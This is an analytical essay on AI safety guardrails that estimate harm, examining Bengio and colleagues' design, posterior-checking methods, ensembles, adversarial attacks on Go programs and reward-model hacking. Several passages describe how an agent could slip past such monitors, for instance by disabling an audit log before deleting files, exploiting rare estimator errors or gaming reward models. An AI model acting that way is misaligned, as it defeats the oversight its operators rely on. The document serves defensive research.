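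In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat this freedom as a safety problem. If several answers are equally correct, a hidden goal inside the predictor could influence which one it gives, for example by leading it to make a self-fulfilling forecast. So they want the training objective to have a single solution for every query. The 2026 paper states formally that the exact answer is unique whenever the premise and the data together have a positive prior probability.

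If a premise has positive probability, the conditional probability of harm given that premise is unique, but it can still be hard to compute. Suppose the premise has probability 10^−8, and the joint probability of premise and harm is 3 × 10^−9. The conditional probability is then 0.3, but an error of 3 × 10^−9 in the joint probability could change it to 0 or 0.6. A network that estimates the conditional probability directly avoids the division, but its training data will contain few such premises, if any.

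An agent can bring about these premises by creating states that are very improbable given the training data. A theory learned from logs may also make no prediction for such states. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that a theory describing how often each state and action occur together gives transition probabilities only for pairs it gives a positive probability. For example, a theory that assigns zero probability to the use of tool B after event A doesn't predict what happens if the agent uses it then.

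The guardrail could refuse such queries, either by blocking the proposed action or by asking a human. But a simple cutoff on the probability of the premise would not work, because every detailed history is improbable. A record of 100 events, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10^−30 even if nothing unusual happened. The guardrail would have to compare the history with others of similar length and detail. It would also need reliable estimates of how unusual a state is, but the network that provides them may be least reliable in unusual states.

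### Harm as it occurs and harm as recorded

The agent can also reach states in which the record of harm is wrong. The 2024 paper models this by dividing each state into a part that shows whether harm occurred and everything else. The specification of harm is correct about the first part unless the rest takes certain values that are hard to reach. An agent that reaches one of these values can cause harm while the system records none. For example, it might turn off the audit log before deleting files.

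Until the recording fails, no amount of data can distinguish a theory that predicts actual harm from one that predicts recorded harm. Suppose the first theory has a weight of 0.005 and the second 0.995. If the agent turns off the audit log and deletes the files, the first theory predicts harm with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.001. The posterior predictive probability of harm is about 0.0055, so a guardrail that averages over the theories approves the action at a threshold of C = 0.01.

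Bengio and colleagues give a partial answer based on the cautious rule. As long as the recording has not yet failed, the probability that the kept set contains both theories approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If tampering with the record is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then try to prevent the first instance of it. In the example, a guardrail with α = 0.001 keeps both theories, uses the higher estimate, 0.9, and blocks the action.

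This protection can disappear after a single failure. If the action runs anyway and the record shows no harm, the weight of the true theory, which predicts actual harm, falls from 0.005 to about 0.0005. This is because it gave that observation a probability of only 0.1, while the other theory gave it 0.999. The new weight is below α, so the guardrail drops the true theory and approves the next attempt. The theorem no longer helps, because it assumes that the true theory generates the data, and after the failure the faulty recording process does. A fault that the agent didn't cause would have the same effect.

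The 2026 design also helps somewhat by treating "harm occurred" as an unobserved fact that must explain many kinds of evidence. If an outage leads to customer complaints, failed payments and a drop in network traffic, an agent that alters one log leaves the other signs in place, and a theory that predicts only the altered log cannot explain them. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge, because a network may hold information it cannot express in words.

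The design records direct measurements as facts, so a reading from a sensor or log that the agent can alter could enter the dataset as a fact about the world. Developers could avoid this by recording only that the sensor displayed a certain value, which lets the Predictor assign some probability to the reading being false.

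## Whether errors can be caught before the agent uses them

An estimator's errors do no damage if its operator catches them first. The operator can check each estimate before the action runs, test the whole estimator before deployment, or search for errors and retrain the estimator on them. These defences can work well on ordinary data. But when an agent learns from approvals, and approval requires passing both the estimator and the check, the harmful proposals it learns to make will be ones that pass both.

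### Checking an estimate against the likelihood

Astronomers already check neural posteriors one query at a time. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used neural posterior estimation to infer the masses, spins and other properties of merging black holes from gravitational waves. The network usually answers in under a minute, but the answer may be wrong. Physicists can also calculate the likelihood, the probability of the data given any one set of properties. This is too slow to do for every possible set, but they can do it for the network's own samples. Each sample θ_i then gets an importance weight,

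w_i = p(θ_i) × p(D | θ_i) / q(θ_i | D),

which is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the probability the network gave that sample. If the network were exact, all the weights would be equal. A sample that the network produces too rarely gets a large weight.

The weights correct the estimate and also show how far off it was. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

*Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) describes the effective sample size as the number of independent draws from the exact posterior that would be as informative as the weighted samples. Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. Weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103, or about 1.6, because one sample dominates. Dividing by the number of samples gives the sample efficiency, which is 41% here.

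Dax and colleagues analysed 42 mergers with 100,000 samples each. The median efficiency was 10.9% with one model of the waves and 4.4% with a slower one. The correction took under an hour per merger with the first model and about ten hours with the second, for which standard methods would need several months. The check also exposed an attack. The researchers adjusted random noise until the network returned almost the same posterior as for a real merger. The efficiency was 0.006% on the fake data and 1.48% on the real data. (Small changes to real data barely moved this network's output, which they attribute partly to its very noisy training data.)

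A guardrail could block any action whose estimate has a low efficiency, but some of the blocks would be false alarms. A cutoff of 1% would have flagged four of the 42 mergers with the first wave model and eight with the second. Only some of the flagged mergers had known faults in the data.

Low efficiency can also trigger a switch to a slower method. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) smooths the largest weights and measures how heavy their tail is. Above 0.7 on this measure, the number of samples required soon becomes impractical, so the workflow passes the dataset to a further step. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025), importance sampling could repair slightly biased posteriors but not those furthest from the truth, and the same measure flagged the failures. An operator can then run Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from the network's samples and moves step by step towards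 the exact posterior. But in a limited time, this method can also miss separate regions of high probability.

All of this requires a computable likelihood, which is available for causal graphs. A network that outputs a harm probability directly has no samples to weight.

### The hypothesis that never turns up

These checks start from samples that the network supplies. Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.4 under one hypothesis and 0.001 under each of the others. The first hypothesis has an exact posterior of 0.1, but the network gives it one in a million, while getting the relative probabilities of the others right. The exact posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.041, so a guardrail with a threshold C of 0.01 should block the action.

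The operator draws 10,000 samples. The chance that the harmful hypothesis is among them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. The check then has two possible results:

| | Harmful hypothesis absent (99%) | Harmful hypothesis drawn once (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Corrected probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Decision at C = 0.01 | Approve | Block |

If the samples include the hypothesis, its weight is 100,000, compared with 0.9 for each of the others, and the effective sample size drops sharply. Otherwise, all the weights are equal and the check shows no problem. To have a 95% chance of drawing the hypothesis, the operator would need about three million samples for this one action.

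On real data, Dax and colleagues' network occasionally gave far too little probability to part of the posterior. A small batch of samples can then miss that part entirely and make the result look more precise than it is. Dax and colleagues expect this type of network to cover the whole posterior, because the training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to something the posterior contains. But a probability of one in a million keeps the loss finite, and like other rare errors, it barely changes the average.

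Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, demonstrated the blind spot with a network that reproduced one of eight clusters exactly and omitted the other seven. The network missed 87% of the probability, yet its sample efficiency was about 99%. Trained networks that covered two of the eight clusters scored 91% to 97%, though their training loss penalized omissions less than neural posterior estimation does. Computing the effective sample size from exact posterior samples would reveal the missing clusters, but *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) warns that generating such samples can take a great deal of computation.

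Xu proposes searching for missing hypotheses without using the network. The search starts from many random points, climbs from each to a nearby peak of the exact distribution, and compares the peaks with the network's samples. On test problems with known answers, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much computation as training. This is encouraging for guardrails, since finding one point in a missing region is easier than training a network to sample the region correctly. But if only one start in 10,000 leads to a certain peak, a search with 1,000 starts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out further missing regions. The search also relies on slopes and curvatures, which hypotheses in the form of computer programs don't have.

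Even a check that catches 99% of the harms a network misses gives limited protection against training. If the odds of the remaining harms double each round, as in the earlier example, the check delays them by fewer than seven rounds.

### Answers that contradict each other

Without a likelihood, an operator can still test whether the network's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the network estimates a 0.004 probability that a patch will cause an outage. In separate queries, it gives a probability of 0.4 that the patched package shares code with the payment service, and a probability of 0.5 that the patch will cause an outage if the code is shared. Together, these two answers imply an outage risk of at least 0.2. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, and the guardrail can block the patch without finding out which.

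There is a similar test for posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the exact posterior, equals the probability of the data, so the ratio should be the same for every hypothesis. This ratio is the importance weight again, but the operator can also calculate it for hypotheses that the network never produces, such as one suggested by an engineer. In the example above, the harmful hypothesis would stand out with a ratio of 100,000.

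The tests require a few extra queries per action, and they miss errors that are consistent with one another. For example, if the network puts the probability of shared code at 0.0001, it can put the risk of an outage at 0.001 without contradiction. An agent trained against such a test will tend to choose actions for which the network's errors are consistent in this way.

### Passing a test on average

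Simulation-based calibration tests a posterior network before deployment. Developers draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, and draw 99 samples from the network's posterior for those data. They then rank the true parameter among the samples. If the posterior is exact, all 100 ranks are equally likely. If the true parameter ranks near the top and bottom too often over many simulations, the network's distributions are too narrow.

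The test finds common faults with little compute, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a network fails on one simulated case in a million, 10,000 simulations will probably include no failure, and even if one did occur, a single odd rank among 10,000 would not stand out.

Developers could count missed harms directly. If they found none in three million independent tests, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one proposal in a million is a missed harm. But someone has to establish the true risk in each test, and the rate of missed harms can still be far higher for an agent that looks for proposals the guardrail wrongly allows.

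### Several networks, refusals and margins

An operator can run several networks and use the highest estimate, so that a harmful action passes only if all of them underestimate it. How much this helps depends on how far their errors differ. Take the earlier plans with true log-odds of −2, which pass a 1% threshold if the estimate is too low by 2.6 or more. Suppose each network's error is the sum of two independent normal parts, each with a standard deviation of 1. One part is the network's own, and the other may be common to all five networks:

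| Guardrail | Harmful plans that pass |
|---|---|
| One network | 1 in 30 |
| Five networks with one part of the error in common | 1 in 1,400 |
| Five networks with independent errors | 1 in 26 million |

If the guardrail also rejects actions on which the networks disagree, an agent that learns from the guardrail's decisions will favour actions that all the networks misjudge in the same way.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and measured how disagreement between them related to answer quality. On ordinary answers from a language model, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). On answers that an adversary had written to produce disagreement, it was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning only when it is large. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can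 miss bad answers that all the models rate highly.

The guardrail can also refuse to judge an action, as the design by Bengio and colleagues allows. It then only has to recognise that the action is unfamiliar, not estimate its risk correctly. But refusals hold up work, and if a guardrail refuses 5% of harmless actions, 72% of tasks with 25 actions run into at least one refusal. Selection also favours harmful actions that look familiar to the guardrail. In tests by Feng and colleagues, attacked images looked familiar to most of the networks.

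A safety margin lowers the threshold for blocking a plan. For the same plans and a single network whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of plans that pass from one in 200 to about one in two million. If the probability of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t², the share drops only to about one in 750. In both cases, the lower threshold also blocks more harmless actions.

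### Searching for errors in Go

Developers can make a network less sensitive in general, with a method such as the Fisher penalty, or they can search for its specific errors. To find errors, they train an adversary to produce inputs on which the network fails, then retrain the network with those inputs added to its training data. Researchers have tested this extensively in the board game Go, where programs use a network to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

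In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It learned to win by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

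*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. In the table, "search" is the number of visits KataGo's look-ahead makes to possible positions before each move. The attackers used 600 visits.

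| Program under attack | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original KataGo | Original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo trained on examples | New | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo trained on examples | New | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
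| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted from the original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was meant to stop. The version of KataGo trained on examples never lost to the original attacker, and the final version from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But each time, a newly trained attacker learned to beat it, usually with another form of the ring attack. These attacks differ only slightly to a human, but KataGo had learned to deal with particular shapes without learning the general rule.

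A guardrail has some advantages over a Go program. It can refuse to decide, whereas KataGo has to move. The agent's task is also harder than a Go attacker's, because it must find a harmful action that earns reward rather than just win. But Go has fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game, so developers can easily tell when the network was wrong. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

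### Retraining reward models

More recently, Bukharin and colleagues applied the same approach to reward models, training an adversary to write answers that scored high on the target model and low on a second one. Human judges confirmed that the attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases on three leading reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

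The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, their adversary no longer succeeded. Language models could then train for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

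To avoid paying for human labels, the method treats a high-scoring answer as bad if the models strongly disagree on it. If developers trained a harm estimator this way, it might learn to block actions that are unfamiliar but harmless. In a simulator, they could instead check whether such actions cause harm.

Several studies from 2026 also report partial success:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found adversarially trained reward models harder to exploit, but saw no significant difference in preference scores between medium and high training strength.
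- *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of exploit and found severe failures on some of them. It reduced these without retraining, by editing the part of the model that produces the score.
- Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, so it had learned more than a list of known cases. However, an attacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, so attacks can carry over too.

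In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for exploits while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of answers and describes bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model checks all new answers for these habits and subtracts a penalty. On a clinical counselling task, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 when the policy was trained with the reward model alone. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

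This method can respond to an exploit only after it appears. The share of replies that began with "Okay" kept rising, as it did without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered that habit. Retraining the reward model on the habits the researchers had found didn't prevent reward hacking either.

The protection a repaired estimator offers also depends on whether the developers' search resembles the agent's. Suppose an estimator has 1,000 separate errors that an agent could use, and the developers find and repair 99% of them, leaving ten. If the agent's search has an independent 1% chance of finding each remaining error, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. If the chance is 50% for each, it will almost certainly find at least one. But if the agent searches the way the developers did, most of the errors it would have found will already be repaired. Developers therefore have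 a reason to use copies of the agent as the adversary.

### Who gains more from extra computation

The main dispute is whether extra computation helps the guardrail more than it helps the agent. Bengio and colleagues expect extra computation to shrink the guardrail's amortization error. The opposing argument is that it also helps the agent search for errors, and the agent needs only one useful error, while the guardrail has to be right about every action available to the agent.

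Some experiments with language models suggest that more computation may help a guardrail resist attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks on unambiguous tasks succeeded less often when the model used more computation to answer, even without adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that the benefit is larger for models that are already robust, and that training on attacked data increases it. This suggests that adversarial training and longer reasoning work best together.

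*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that more computation at inference time can make smaller open models more robust, but found that it consistently made models less robust if their intermediate reasoning was accessible. A guardrail should therefore hide its reasoning from the agent. None of these experiments tested a harm estimator that an agent had trained against.

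In Go, the value of extra search varied greatly with the attack. Against the original attacker, about 2,400 times as much search reduced KataGo's loss rate only from 97% to 72%. But the separately trained attacker's win rate against the final version fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. A likely explanation is that extra search helps much only when it leads to positions that the network judges correctly. Sampling from a posterior has a similar limit. With ten times as many samples, the chance of drawing the harmful hypothesis in the earlier example rises from 1% to only about 10%.

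The computation needed for checking also matters. Suppose the guardrail uses ten times as much computation on each proposal, and this makes missed harms ten times rarer. An agent that retries blindly then needs ten times as many proposals to get a harmful one approved. The guardrail has to check them all, so its total computation rises a hundredfold while the agent's rises tenfold. The operator can avoid this in deployment by stopping the agent after, say, 20 refusals, but such a limit would be impractical in training, where developers may need millions of proposals.

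Keeping the guardrail's weights private also helps, because the agent cannot follow the network's gradient or practise on a copy. Errors in one network don't always carry over to another. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred only weakly from one of their three reward models and not at all between the other two. In Go, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, which it had never trained against. That is far below 97%, but a guardrail that missed 2.5% of harmful actions would still be dangerous. Privacy matters less if the agent trains on the guardrail's approval. The break-in at Hugging Face also suggests that an operator has to protect the weights from the agent itself.

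The order of training may matter as much as the amount of computation. In the nine rounds of Go, whichever side had trained last usually won. With at least a little search, each version of KataGo beat the earlier attackers, and most new attackers beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them once they were known. By analogy, a guardrail is more likely to succeed if developers train the agent without it, freeze the agent, and then train the guardrail against copies of that agent. This advantage shrinks if the agent can keep learning after deployment, either from refusals during a task or from later training on its own logs.
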